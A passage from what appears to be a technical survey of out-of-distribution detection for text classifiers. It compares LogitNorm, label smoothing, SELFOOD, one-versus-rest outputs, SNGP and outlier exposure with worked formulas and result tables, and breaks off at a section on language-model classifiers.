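L = −ln [exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_j exp(z_j / (τ‖z‖))],

where y is the correct label and τ is a constant chosen in advance.

With τ = 0.5, the logits (2, 1, 0) become (1.79, 0.89, 0), which give a loss of 0.45 if the first label is correct. Doubling the original logits to (4, 2, 0) also doubles their norm, so the loss stays the same. The loss can fall only if the logits change direction. It is lowest in the direction (2, −1, −1), where the correct label has the highest logit and the other two are equal, which gives a loss of 0.16.

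The constant τ limits how confident the normalised output can be. With ten labels and τ = 1, the correct label cannot receive more than 45% of the probability, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues therefore used much smaller values, such as 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

After training, the classifier computes confidence from the unnormalised logits. The two photographs mentioned earlier both had a confidence of 1.0 under ordinary training. With LogitNorm, confidence was 0.66 for the familiar one and 0.14 for the house number. The average norm was 1.48 on familiar photographs and 0.49 on house numbers, compared with 12.80 and 10.91 under ordinary training. The loss does not depend on the norm, so this wider relative gap is a by-product of training.

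Making the logits smaller does not by itself improve detection. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty on the logit norm to ordinary cross-entropy, the average norms fell to 1.90 and 1.74, which are almost equal. The penalty raised average FPR95 over six unfamiliar datasets from 49.5% to 57.6%, while LogitNorm reduced it to 15.7%.

#### Where LogitNorm helps less

The improvement was smaller for a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Average FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, but on photographs of places it barely changed, from 81.1% to 80.2%. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested LogitNorm on ImageNet in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*. The method raised AUROC from 85.2% to 91.5% on images quite unlike the training data, but lowered it from 76.0% to 74.6% on images more similar to the training data.

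Ding and colleagues found that LogitNorm concentrates the representations in a few directions. This could harm distance scores, which often rely on directions the final layer ignores. Their version divides the logits by the representation's average distance from the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. It scored 93.2% and 76.9% on the same two groups of images.

Wei and colleagues found that LogitNorm barely changed accuracy compared with ordinary training. Accuracy stayed at 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 75.2% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100. Ding and colleagues, however, report that LogitNorm reduces accuracy.

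Anyone who reads a LogitNorm model's confidence as a probability needs to correct it first with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the calibration error from 67 points to 0.4, compared with from 3.2 to 0.7 for a model with ordinary training.

All of these experiments used images. The benefit may be smaller for a language model fine-tuned for a few epochs, because its logits have less time to grow than those of an image network trained for 200 epochs.

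### Label smoothing

Label smoothing limits the logits by changing the target probabilities. With K labels, the target for the correct label is 1 − ε + ε/K instead of 1, and the target for each of the others is ε/K. With three labels and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The loss on that example is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln 28, or about 3.3, and a larger gap increases the loss.

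There is little theoretical reason to expect label smoothing to improve detection. If an ideal classifier has confidence c in a text under ordinary training, smoothing changes it to (1 − ε)c + ε/K. The texts stay in the same order of confidence and keep their predicted labels, so AUROC and accuracy don't change. Real networks are not ideal, and smoothing can affect what they learn, but the smoothed targets contain no information about unfamiliar text. Rashid and colleagues similarly argue that regularisation methods designed for calibration do not solve overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

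The text results described earlier concern calibration, so they do not show that smoothing improves the ranking needed for detection.

### SELFOOD

*SELFOOD* (Mekala, Samavedhi and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier by comparing different texts' probabilities for the same label, whereas cross-entropy compares the labels for one text. For example, the probability of *balance* should be higher for a balance request than for a lost-card request. Mekala and colleagues reason that an out-of-distribution text belongs to none of the labels, so a model trained this way should give all of them a low probability. The probabilities can't literally all be low, because softmax makes them add up to 1, but they can be spread evenly.

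For a text x₁ with label y₁ and a text x₂ with a different label, the loss is

L = SiLU(p(y₁ | x₂) − p(y₁ | x₁)), where SiLU(d) = d / (1 + exp(−d)).

Suppose the model gives *balance* a probability of 0.7 for the balance request and 0.4 for the lost-card request. The difference is −0.3 and the loss is −0.13. If the probability for the lost-card request falls to 0.1, the difference becomes −0.6 and the loss falls to −0.21. Training sums this loss over all pairs of texts in a batch that have different labels.

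It also uses only half of the gradient. The update lowers the probability of *balance* for the lost-card request but does not directly raise it for the balance request. With BERT trained on climate questions and tested on *New York Times* articles, this approach had an AUROC of 97.8%. The AUROC fell to 82.4% when the gradient went only through the correct label's probability, and to 49.2% when it went through both.

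#### Does the loss stop at zero?

In Mekala and colleagues' formula, the loss is zero when the two probabilities are equal and negative when the ranking is right. At full separation, where the probabilities are 1 and 0, it is about −0.27. This contradicts their statement that the loss becomes zero once the ranking is right, which would remove the incentive for overconfidence.

The loss keeps falling until the probabilities are fully separated, but its gradient with respect to the difference between them shrinks from 0.5 when they are equal to about 0.07 at full separation. SELFOOD therefore weakens the pressure towards extreme probabilities without removing it. With ReLU in place of SiLU, the loss would reach zero and stay there.

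#### Detection results

Mekala and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on each of four datasets (*New York Times* articles, Yelp reviews, climate questions and TREC questions) and used the other three as unfamiliar text. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, over three training runs for seven of the twelve dataset pairs.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | BERT, cross-entropy | BERT, SELFOOD | RoBERTa, cross-entropy | RoBERTa, SELFOOD |
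|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → climate questions | 48.6 | 97.9 | 78.2 | 73.2 |
| Yelp → *New York Times* | 63.4 | 79.4 | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| *New York Times* → Yelp | 99.2 | 95.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Climate questions → TREC | 94.9 | 99.4 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| Climate questions → Yelp | 93.8 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 72.3 |
| Climate questions → *New York Times* | 93.2 | 97.8 | 89.6 | 68.6 |
| TREC → *New York Times* | 97.6 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 |

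SELFOOD improved AUROC on eleven of the twelve pairs with BERT but on only eight with RoBERTa, where two of the declines were larger than 14 points. The results also depend on the measure. When RoBERTa was trained on climate questions and tested on Yelp, AUROC fell by 14 points, but FPR95 improved from 79.5% to 37.6%.

Most of these pairs differ in source, topic and task at once, so the perfect scores may partly reflect surface differences that are easy to detect. In a closer test, Mekala and colleagues used two other news datasets as unfamiliar text for BERT trained on the *New York Times*. AUROC rose from 86.5% to 100% on AG News and from 91.9% to 94.2% on newsgroup posts, although FPR95 on the newsgroup posts worsened slightly, from 25.4% to 28.2%. They did not test classes held out from a single dataset, which is usually harder.

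Using Mahalanobis distance on SELFOOD's representations improved detection further. For Yelp and the *New York Times*, AUROC rose from 79.4% to 97.4%. Without Mahalanobis results for a cross-entropy model, we can't tell how much of this performance comes from SELFOOD and how much from the distance score.

#### The loss of accuracy

SELFOOD cannot replace the original classifier. The table gives BERT's accuracy on familiar text.

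| Dataset | Cross-entropy (%) | SELFOOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 26 labels | 97.4 | 0.3 |
| Climate questions, 8 labels | 85.1 | 9.5 |
| Yelp, 5 labels | 69.5 | 20.0 |
| TREC, 6 labels | 97.1 | 1.8 |

Mekala and colleagues explain that the loss never compares the labels for a single text. That alone would not obviously push accuracy so far below the 17% expected from guessing among TREC's six labels. The model may be giving most texts the same rare label. With 26 labels and batches of 16 texts, every batch is missing at least ten labels. The loss doesn't lower the probability of missing labels, so probability could build up on those that seldom appear.

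Adding a comparison between labels did not solve the problem, because it lowered AUROC from 97.8% to 67.3% on climate questions and the *New York Times*. A practical system would have to run SELFOOD alongside an ordinary classifier, which would roughly double the computation for each text.

### Correctness ranking loss

Correctness ranking loss, which Mekala and colleagues take from a 2020 paper by Moon and colleagues, also compares examples but keeps cross-entropy as the main loss. It adds a term that encourages the model to be more confident on examples it has usually classified correctly so far in training than on those it has often got wrong.

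This goal is closer to error detection than to OOD detection, which helps explain why the method had a higher AUROC than plain cross-entropy in only two of 24 comparisons by Mekala and colleagues. With RoBERTa trained on TREC, its AUROC was between 23% and 30%, so the model was usually more confident on unfamiliar text than on familiar text.

This method may have been at a disadvantage because the models trained for only about five epochs, which gave it few chances to record whether each example was classified correctly. Mekala and colleagues did not report its accuracy, but since cross-entropy remains part of the loss, there is no reason to expect accuracy to collapse as SELFOOD's did.

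### One-versus-rest outputs

A one-versus-rest layer replaces softmax with a separate binary classifier for each label. It turns each logit z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and these probabilities need not add up to 1.

A one-versus-rest loss trains a sigmoid for each label, penalising a low probability for the correct label and a high one for any other. Unlike softmax cross-entropy, it gives the overall level of the logits a meaning. For the logits (−3, −4, −5), softmax gives a confidence of 0.665, the same as for (2, 1, 0). The sigmoids give 0.047, 0.018 and 0.007, and because all three are low, the system can reject the text.

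*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) applies this layer to text and sets a separate threshold for each label. It computes a standard deviation σ from how far below 1 the label's probability falls on its own training texts, then sets the threshold at 1 − 3σ or 0.5, whichever is higher. If σ is 0.1, a text needs a probability of at least 0.7 for that label. The system rejects a text if every label's probability is below its threshold.

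They trained on some of the classes in a dataset and tested on all of them. The table gives macro-F1 on newsgroup posts, which is the F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) averaged over the known classes and a "rejected" class. OpenMax is an earlier method that adds a rejection option to a network trained with softmax.

| Share of classes in training | OpenMax | One-versus-rest, threshold 0.5 | One-versus-rest, fitted thresholds |
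|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 75% | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

When training included every class, the one-versus-rest network classified text at least as well as an ordinary softmax network. It scored 92.6 versus 91.9 on 20 newsgroups, and 69.8 versus 69.2 on product reviews from 50 categories.

Shu and colleagues used a small convolutional network, so these results may not carry over to BERT. They also did not test a simple threshold on softmax confidence, which would have shown how much the new output layer contributed. The layer is trained to separate each class only from the other known classes. If the word "card" is enough to separate lost-card requests from every other known intent, a question about birthday cards can still get a high probability.

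### SNGP and distance-aware outputs

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start from what an ideal classifier should do with unfamiliar inputs. If nothing is known about the labels outside the training distribution, the safest prediction in the worst case is

p(y | x) = q · p_in(y | x) + (1 − q) / K,

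where q is the probability that x is in-distribution and p_in is the classifier's usual prediction. With three labels, a usual confidence of 0.95 and q = 0.4, the confidence becomes 0.38 + 0.20 = 0.58.

This rule suits semantic shifts better than background shifts, where the usual prediction may still be right. It also includes no method for finding q. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) uses distance from the training data as a substitute for q.

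#### The output layer

A Gaussian process gives each prediction a mean and a variance, and with the right settings the variance rises with distance from the training examples. An exact version is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates it in four steps:

1. Convert the representation h into D numbers, Φ = √(2/D) cos(−Wh + b), where W and b are random and stay fixed. Similar representations produce similar values of Φ.
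2. Compute each logit as m_k = Φ · β_k. Training learns the weights β_k with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights.
3. Compute the matrix S = [I + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) Φ_i Φ_iᵀ]⁻¹ from the training texts, where p_i is the confidence on text i. The variance for a new text is v = Φᵀ S Φ, which is large if few training texts have a similar Φ.
4. Average the softmax probabilities over logits drawn from a normal distribution with mean m_k and variance v.

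A common shortcut for the last step divides every logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the confidence is 0.665 if v is 0 and 0.489 if v is 10. The divisor works like a temperature that varies from text to text. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, it can change how texts rank by confidence even when there are only two labels.

#### Keeping distances meaningful

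The output layer cannot distinguish a familiar text from an unfamiliar one if the network gives both the same representation. SNGP is meant to prevent this with spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer's weights can stretch any vector.

The guarantee applies to networks built from blocks of the form h(x) = x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α < 1, each block shrinks the distance between two inputs to no less than 1 − α times what it was before that block. The guarantee becomes very weak over many blocks. With α = 0.95 and 12 blocks, the final distance could be as little as 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the original.

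The guarantee does not cover the BERT experiments. Liu, Lin and colleagues normalised only the layer between BERT's last transformer block and the output, because they found that pretrained BERT already preserved distances well and that further limits could hurt it. That layer does not add its input back to its output, so limiting its weights stops it from stretching distances, but it can still shrink them to zero. Fine-tuning can also erase differences that pretraining preserved, as the previous section showed.

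#### Results on CLINC

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives averages over ten training runs of BERT on CLINC. The running times in the table come from the 2020 paper.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | AUROC (%) | Time per request (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5 | 2.4 | 89.7 | 10.4 |
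| Spectral normalization only | 95.4 | 3.7 | 92.2 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9 | 7.5 | 94.1 | 18.9 |
| SNGP (both) | 96.6 | 1.4 | 96.9 | 17.4 |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 96.1 | 2.1 | 93.8 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of 10 models | 97.5 | 1.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |

SNGP detected out-of-scope requests about as well as an ensemble of ten models in about a fifth of the time. Its two changes to BERT, spectral normalization and a Gaussian process output layer, each improved AUROC on their own but slightly reduced accuracy. Combining them kept accuracy at the level of ordinary BERT. An ensemble of ten SNGP models did a little better than a single one, with an AUROC of 97.3% and an accuracy of 97.4%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods but points out that one model cannot reflect the differences between separately trained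 networks, which is consistent with the ensemble's improvement.

Training settings may explain part of the improvement. SNGP was trained for 40 epochs, while the papers give 150 epochs and twice the step size for "the original BERT model". If the baseline used those settings, the two models differed in more than the output layer.

Other results on CLINC make the advantage look smaller. Podolskiy and colleagues reached 97.3% with BERT and Mahalanobis distance, and 97.1% with RoBERTa and plain softmax confidence. Their training differed, so gaps of less than a point mean little. Still, a team that already has a fine-tuned classifier could try Mahalanobis distance before retraining.

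On images, SNGP helped less when the unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 79.9% to 84.6% on house numbers, but only from 79.5% to 79.8% on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with different classes. Spectral normalization also added little on images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process layer alone scored 96.4% on house numbers, and the full method, which adds spectral normalization, scored 96.0%.

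## Training with examples of unfamiliar text

A classifier trained only on its known classes is not penalized for being confident about unfamiliar text. One remedy is to add some unfamiliar texts, called outliers, to the training data and train the classifier to treat them differently. This can greatly improve detection, even of text quite unlike the outliers. It helps least when the text to be detected closely resembles the known classes and the outliers do not.

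### A reject class or a second loss term

A reject class is an extra label for text that fits none of the others. An assistant with 150 intents, for example, gets a 151st output, and training uses ordinary cross-entropy with every outlier labelled "none of these". The probability of that label can serve as the OOD score.

Outlier exposure keeps the original K labels and adds a second term to the loss. For familiar texts x with labels y, and outliers x′, the loss is

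L = mean[−ln p(y | x)] + λ · mean[−(1/K) Σ_k ln p(k | x′)].

The second term is lowest, at ln K, when the classifier gives every label the same probability on every outlier. The constant λ sets how much the outliers count. Suppose a batch for the three-label assistant contains two requests and two outliers.

| Text | Logits | Probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Balance* request | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 |
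| *Lost card* request | (0, 1, 3) | 0.042, 0.114, 0.844 | 0.17 |
| First outlier | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.41 |
| Second outlier | (0, 0, 0) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 |

The requests have an average loss of 0.29 and the outliers 1.25, so with λ = 1 the total is 1.54. The second outlier's loss is already at its minimum. The derivative of the first outlier's loss with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K, which gives 0.332, −0.089 and −0.243. Training therefore lowers its *balance* logit and raises the other two. The *balance* request has the same logits but needs the opposite change, so the network must learn to distinguish the two texts.

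#### What an ideal classifier would learn

Let p_in(x) be how common a text is among the familiar examples and p_out(x) how common it is among the supplied outliers. The probabilities that minimise the outlier-exposure loss follow the rule that SNGP approximates using distance, a weighted average of the usual prediction and an even spread over the labels. The weight on the usual prediction now depends on the outliers:

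q = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)].

An ideal reject class with the same weighting would have a probability of 1 − q, so both designs learn the same ratio.

Suppose a text is three times as common among the outliers as among familiar requests. With λ = 1, q is 0.25, so outlier exposure lowers a usual confidence of 0.95 to 0.49, while a classifier with a reject class gives that class a probability of 0.75. A familiar request that could equally mean *balance* or *transfer* has a similar confidence, 0.50, but a reject probability near zero. In theory, a reject class is therefore better at telling ambiguous text from unfamiliar text, but Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced outlier exposure in 2018, found classifiers with a reject class less competitive. They give no figures for that comparison.

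### Outlier exposure on text

Their text classifiers were small recurrent networks without pretraining. They trained each for five epochs on its task, then for two more with Wikipedia sentences as outliers and λ = 1. The unfamiliar test texts came from ten other sources, including image captions, restaurant reviews, emails and weblogs. The table gives averages over these sources and ten training runs. False alarms are the share of familiar texts flagged when the threshold is set to flag 90% of the unfamiliar ones.

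| Familiar data | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) | False alarms before (%) | False alarms after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7 | 97.7 | 42.4 | 4.9 |
| TREC questions | 82.1 | 99.3 | 43.5 | 0.8 |
| SST film reviews | 61.6 | 89.3 | 74.9 | 27.3 |

None of the test texts came from the Wikipedia collection, so the networks learned to recognise more than the outliers used in training. Using Project Gutenberg books as the outliers instead of Wikipedia gave almost the same result on film reviews, an AUROC of 90.1%.

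However, the starting point was low. Even with outlier exposure, the film-review network reached only 86.8% on SNLI captions and 88.3% on Multi30K captions, less than BERT Base achieved without outlier exposure in the 2020 tests described earlier. Pretraining may therefore provide some of the same benefit, and these experiments do not show how much outlier exposure would add to BERT.

The biggest improvement for the film-review classifier was on Yelp, where AUROC rose from 54.2% to 92.7%. This helps detect a change of source, but high confidence on Yelp reviews can be justified, as discussed earlier. The training may remove that justified confidence, even though Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep accuracy on familiar text almost unchanged.

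### Real out-of-scope requests in CLINC150

For an assistant, the most relevant outliers are requests that users might make. Larson and colleagues built the CLINC150 dataset partly to test what a classifier can learn from such requests. Its 150 intents cover ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The dataset also has out-of-scope queries, which match none of the intents, with 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

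Some of those 1,200 queries were failed attempts by crowd workers to write a request for one of the intents. Others came from prompts about topics on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four queries kept from each prompt. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. No prompt contributed to both the training and test sets, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by memorising topics.

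Larson and colleagues compared three approaches:

- A threshold on the classifier's confidence, which needs no outliers in training. They chose the threshold on validation data that included out-of-scope queries.
- A 151st class for out-of-scope queries.
- A separate binary detector, which decides whether a query is in scope before another classifier picks the intent.

The table shows the results for BERT, for a small network that uses ready-made sentence embeddings (MLP), and for a convolutional network (CNN). Recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the system recognised.

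| Approach | BERT, in-scope accuracy (%) | BERT, recall (%) | MLP, recall (%) | CNN, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 96.2 | 52.3 | 49.1 | 30.9 |
| Extra class, 100 outliers | 96.9 | 40.3 | 47.4 | 18.9 |
| Extra class, 250 outliers | 96.7 | 59.2 | 53.9 | 34.2 |
| Binary detector, 250 outliers and 1,000 in-scope queries | 94.4 | 46.5 | 52.8 | 25.6 |
| Binary detector, 250 outliers and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0 | 40.4 | 32.4 | 39.7 |

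BERT classified at least 94% of in-scope queries correctly with every approach but always recognised fewer than 60% of out-of-scope ones. The highest out-of-scope recall in the study was 66.0%, achieved by the assistant platform Rasa with an extra class for out-of-scope queries and 250 training examples of them. With only 100 such examples, BERT did better with a threshold than with an extra class.

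These recall figures depend on the threshold for rejecting a query. The validation set had 30 in-scope queries for every out-of-scope one, which may have favoured thresholds that reject very few queries. Podolskiy and colleagues later detected 87.5% of out-of-scope queries with RoBERTa's softmax confidence while rejecting 5% of in-scope ones.

Larson and colleagues attribute better recall to a higher proportion of outliers in the training data. For BERT, the number or variety of outliers seems to matter more. Halving the in-scope training data raised BERT's recall only from 40.3% to 40.9%, while adding 150 outliers instead raised it to 59.2%.

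The Wikipedia sentences helped the convolutional network but not BERT or the MLP. This may be because an encyclopedia sentence looks so unlike a request that a strong model can reject it on style alone, without learning which requests the assistant can handle. The comparison is confounded because the detector with Wikipedia sentences also trained on about 15 times as many in-scope queries.

### Making outliers from the training data

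Collecting good outliers takes expert work, so several methods create them from familiar examples.

#### Mixing two classes

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, take the BERT representations of two requests with different intents, h_α and h_β, and combine them:

h_out = θ h_β + (1 − θ) h_α,

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. They assign the result to a reject class, along with sentences from public datasets for other tasks, and train the whole classifier with cross-entropy.

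If *balance* and *transfer* have their centres at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), mixing them with θ = 0.5 gives (0, 0), between the classes. Mixtures always lie between training representations, so the sentences from other datasets have to cover the regions beyond them. When θ is close to 0 or 1, the mixture is nearly an ordinary request. About 10% of mixtures are at least 95% one request, and training on these may make the classifier reject some familiar text.

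The tests used only some of each dataset's intents for training and treated the rest as unfamiliar. The table gives macro-F1 over the known intents and the reject class. The middle column uses the local outlier factor, which compares how densely training examples surround a text with how densely they surround its neighbours.

| Dataset and share of intents known | Softmax confidence | Local outlier factor | Training with outliers |
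|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 25% | 51.2 | 67.7 | 80.7 |
| CLINC150, 75% | 81.8 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| Banking, 25% | 48.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Banking, 75% | 80.8 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Stack Overflow, 25% | 45.7 | 50.8 | 65.6 |
| Stack Overflow, 75% | 77.6 | 82.3 | 85.9 |

Accuracy would be misleading here. With a quarter of CLINC150's intents known, about 80% of the test queries are unfamiliar, so a system that rejected every query would be about 80% accurate. Zhan and colleagues' method reached 88.4%, and the local outlier factor reached 76.5%.

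The advantage almost disappears on CLINC150 when most intents are known, and later tests did not always find it. *DROID* reports results for the same method on Stack Overflow with a quarter of the classes known. The method's F1 on unfamiliar questions was 52.2%, compared with 91.0% for one that learns a boundary around each known class without using outliers.

*DROID* trains a reject class on both kinds of outlier and finds little benefit beyond a few hundred of each. Using 500 of each instead of 100 raised F1 on unfamiliar banking requests from 86.3% to 90.5% when three-quarters of the intents were known.

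#### Perturbing the word embeddings

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, create outliers by changing the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the word pieces before BERT processes them. They assume that realistic texts occupy a thin region of this space, called the data manifold, and try to step outside it:

1. Add a small random change to the embeddings of a training text.
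2. Compute which direction of change in each number would increase the classification loss.
3. Move every number by a fixed amount in that direction, then adjust the result so that the largest total change is 0.001.
4. Penalise the classifier if its output for the new embeddings has low entropy.

A second set of artificial examples stays near the manifold. Each example is a text moved very slightly towards another, as measured by BERT's representation, and its label combines 90% of the first text's label with 10% of the second's. The classifier trains on both sets together with the original texts.

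Kong and colleagues measured detection by averaging the F1 score for flagging unfamiliar text over 50 confidence thresholds up to 0.5. The table shows four of their six tests.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | BERT | Temperature scaling | Both sets of artificial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups → SST-2 | 21.7 | 32.6 | 63.9 |
| 15 newsgroups → 5 others | 2.7 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Scientific articles → news | 49.8 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
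| 100 scientific fields → 34 others | 23.1 | 28.1 | 35.6 |

A model scores better on this measure if it has low confidence on unfamiliar text, as well as if it ranks familiar text above unfamiliar text. Temperature scaling improves the score considerably but has only a limited effect on ranking, so the scores in the table can't be compared with AUROC results. Accuracy on familiar newsgroups hardly changed, and calibration error fell from 11.6 to 4.4 points.

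The two sets of examples helped with different kinds of unfamiliar text. On SST-2, the off-manifold outliers alone scored 55.4, while the near-manifold examples alone scored at most 43.9. On held-out newsgroups, where every score was low, the near-manifold examples did better, scoring up to 7.9 compared with 6.2 for the outliers.

#### Deleting, shuffling and replacing words

A perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any actual words. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (2022) argues that perturbing embeddings suits text poorly because text is discrete. In *NoiER*, Jang and Lukasiewicz instead corrupt the training sentences by deleting words at random, shuffling them or replacing them with random words. They then train the classifier to assign equal probability to every label for the corrupted sentences. Their loss is cross-entropy plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which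 measures how far the classifier's output is from uniform.

The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for DistilBERT averaged over ten training runs.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | Ordinary training | All three kinds of noise | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News headlines → tweets | 77.0 | 82.1 | 92.9 |
| True and fake headlines → tweets | 59.9 | 76.6 | 80.2 |
| COVID tweets → headlines | 41.6 | 88.9 | 92.6 |

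The classifier's F1 score on familiar text fell by no more than 1.4 points. Adding random noise to sentence representations instead made detection worse, lowering AUROC on AG News from 77.0% to 71.4%. This fits the objection to continuous perturbations, although Kong and colleagues choose the direction of their changes and do not rely on random noise alone.

Differences in length may explain part of the success. The tweets average 42 tokens, and the two sets of headlines average 10 and 17. Deleting words was the best noise for the tweet classifier, and deleting 40% of a tweet leaves about 25 tokens, which could train the model to treat short text as unfamiliar. With AG News, where the unfamiliar tweets are longer than the headlines, deletion alone reached only 64.6% in an ablation, compared with 93.6% for replacement alone.

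The right noise therefore depends on the unfamiliar text. Jang and Lukasiewicz tuned their settings with a score that compares the classifier's output on familiar and unfamiliar text, so the results in the "best" column depend on having some unfamiliar text for tuning.

### Outliers written by language models

Outliers written by a language model can be fluent, unlike shuffled sentences. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) to write outliers, then trained Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) on two known labels and a reject class. One classifier detected toxic comments. Another classified an AI system's responses as harmful or not, with examples of non-violent unethical behaviour as its familiar data. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

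| Familiar → unfamiliar | Softmax confidence | Energy | Written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments → maths problems | 100.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Comments → programming problems | 100.0 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Comments → film reviews | 92.3 | 70.4 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Comments → statements about minority groups | 92.8 | 84.9 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Unethical behaviour → sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7 | 92.5 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
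| Unethical behaviour → discrimination and hate speech | 93.4 | 92.9 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

Training with written outliers worked nearly as well as training with real ones on maths and programming, but it left more than half of the unfamiliar text undetected in both tests within the harm dataset. In the first of those tests, accuracy on familiar text also fell, from 83.5% to 68.9%.

The training data seem to matter more than the detector's design. In three tests with toxic comments, a separate binary detector did about as well as the reject class and left the original classifier's accuracy unchanged. A smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, also generated useful outliers, with an FPR95 of 13.6% on film reviews and 18.8% on statements about minority groups.

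The main weakness of the experiment is that the prompts describe the test data. When the test data were maths problems or film reviews, Abbas and colleagues asked Llama for the same kind of text. For maths, they also asked for solutions whose final answer follows the same unusual marker as in the test dataset. The results show that a language model can imitate a kind of unfamiliar text that the developer expects. They are weaker evidence about requests that nobody anticipated. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* addresses this problem more directly by generating new labels as well as examples.

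Better detection also did not always lead to fewer mistakes. In the test on sexual content, drugs and weapons, Abbas and colleagues removed the 20% of texts that each method ranked as most suspicious. Their method removed 44% of the unfamiliar texts, and softmax confidence removed 27%. But softmax confidence gave a slightly lower overall error rate, because it also removed familiar texts that the classifier was unsure about.

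### Does the classifier learn only the supplied outliers?

The central objection can be stated precisely using the formula for an ideal classifier, in which the ratio q depends on how common a text is among the *supplied* outliers. If a text is rare both among those outliers and in the familiar data, the loss barely constrains the output, and detection depends on how the network generalises.

The Wikipedia experiments show that this training can generalise widely. Abbas and colleagues found a similar effect with written outliers. A classifier trained on maths problems and statements about minority groups detected programming problems with an FPR95 of zero. This is an easy test, because programming problems look very different from online comments.

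Results are less favourable on harder image tests. Hendrycks and colleagues used large collections of varied photographs as outliers. The table compares their average AUROC over all unfamiliar datasets with their AUROC on the dataset most like the training data.

| Classifier | Average, before → after (%) | Most similar dataset, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 → 87.9 | CIFAR-10: 75.4 → 75.7 |
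| 365 kinds of place | 66.5 → 90.6 | 69 other kinds of place: 61.5 → 63.1 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 64.9 → 92.2 | 800 other ImageNet classes: 72.8 → 97.9 |

In the first two rows, outlier exposure greatly improved the average but did almost nothing for new classes that resembled the old ones. It did help with such classes in the third row, where the outliers came from the same larger collection as the test images, with the test classes removed. Outliers that resemble the old classes can therefore teach a classifier to detect new classes that also resemble them, even when the outliers include no examples of those new classes.

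#### Diverse and near-boundary outliers

One reply to the objection is to train on more diverse outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this helped a CIFAR-10 classifier up to a point. Its area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection performance, was 78.5% after exposure to 10 classes from CIFAR-100, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. The size and realism of the outlier set also mattered. Networks quickly memorised the pattern in images distorted with noise and became no better at detecting other kinds of outlier.

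Another response is to choose outliers near the boundary of the familiar data. In the text experiments, editing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training text significantly improved detection. Without these edits, the network could rely on superficial cues, as may have happened with BERT on CLINC150. But giving more weight to difficult outliers made detection slightly worse on obvious anomalies such as noise, so near-boundary examples can't replace varied ones.

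For an assistant, this favours training on a few hundred checked out-of-scope requests together with more varied text. The requests take more work to collect, but on CLINC150, adding 150 of them to the training data raised BERT's recall by 19 points.

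## Detecting unfamiliar inputs when the classifier is a large language model

A large language model can classify text without the extra layer that BERT needs, either by writing the label's name or by picking a label from a list in its prompt. Softmax confidence means something different in each case. If the model has been fine-tuned to write labels, its confidence detects even closely related new intents fairly well, although distance scores do better. Without fine-tuning, its confidence is sometimes worse than random guessing at detecting new intents.

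### Three ways to classify with a language model

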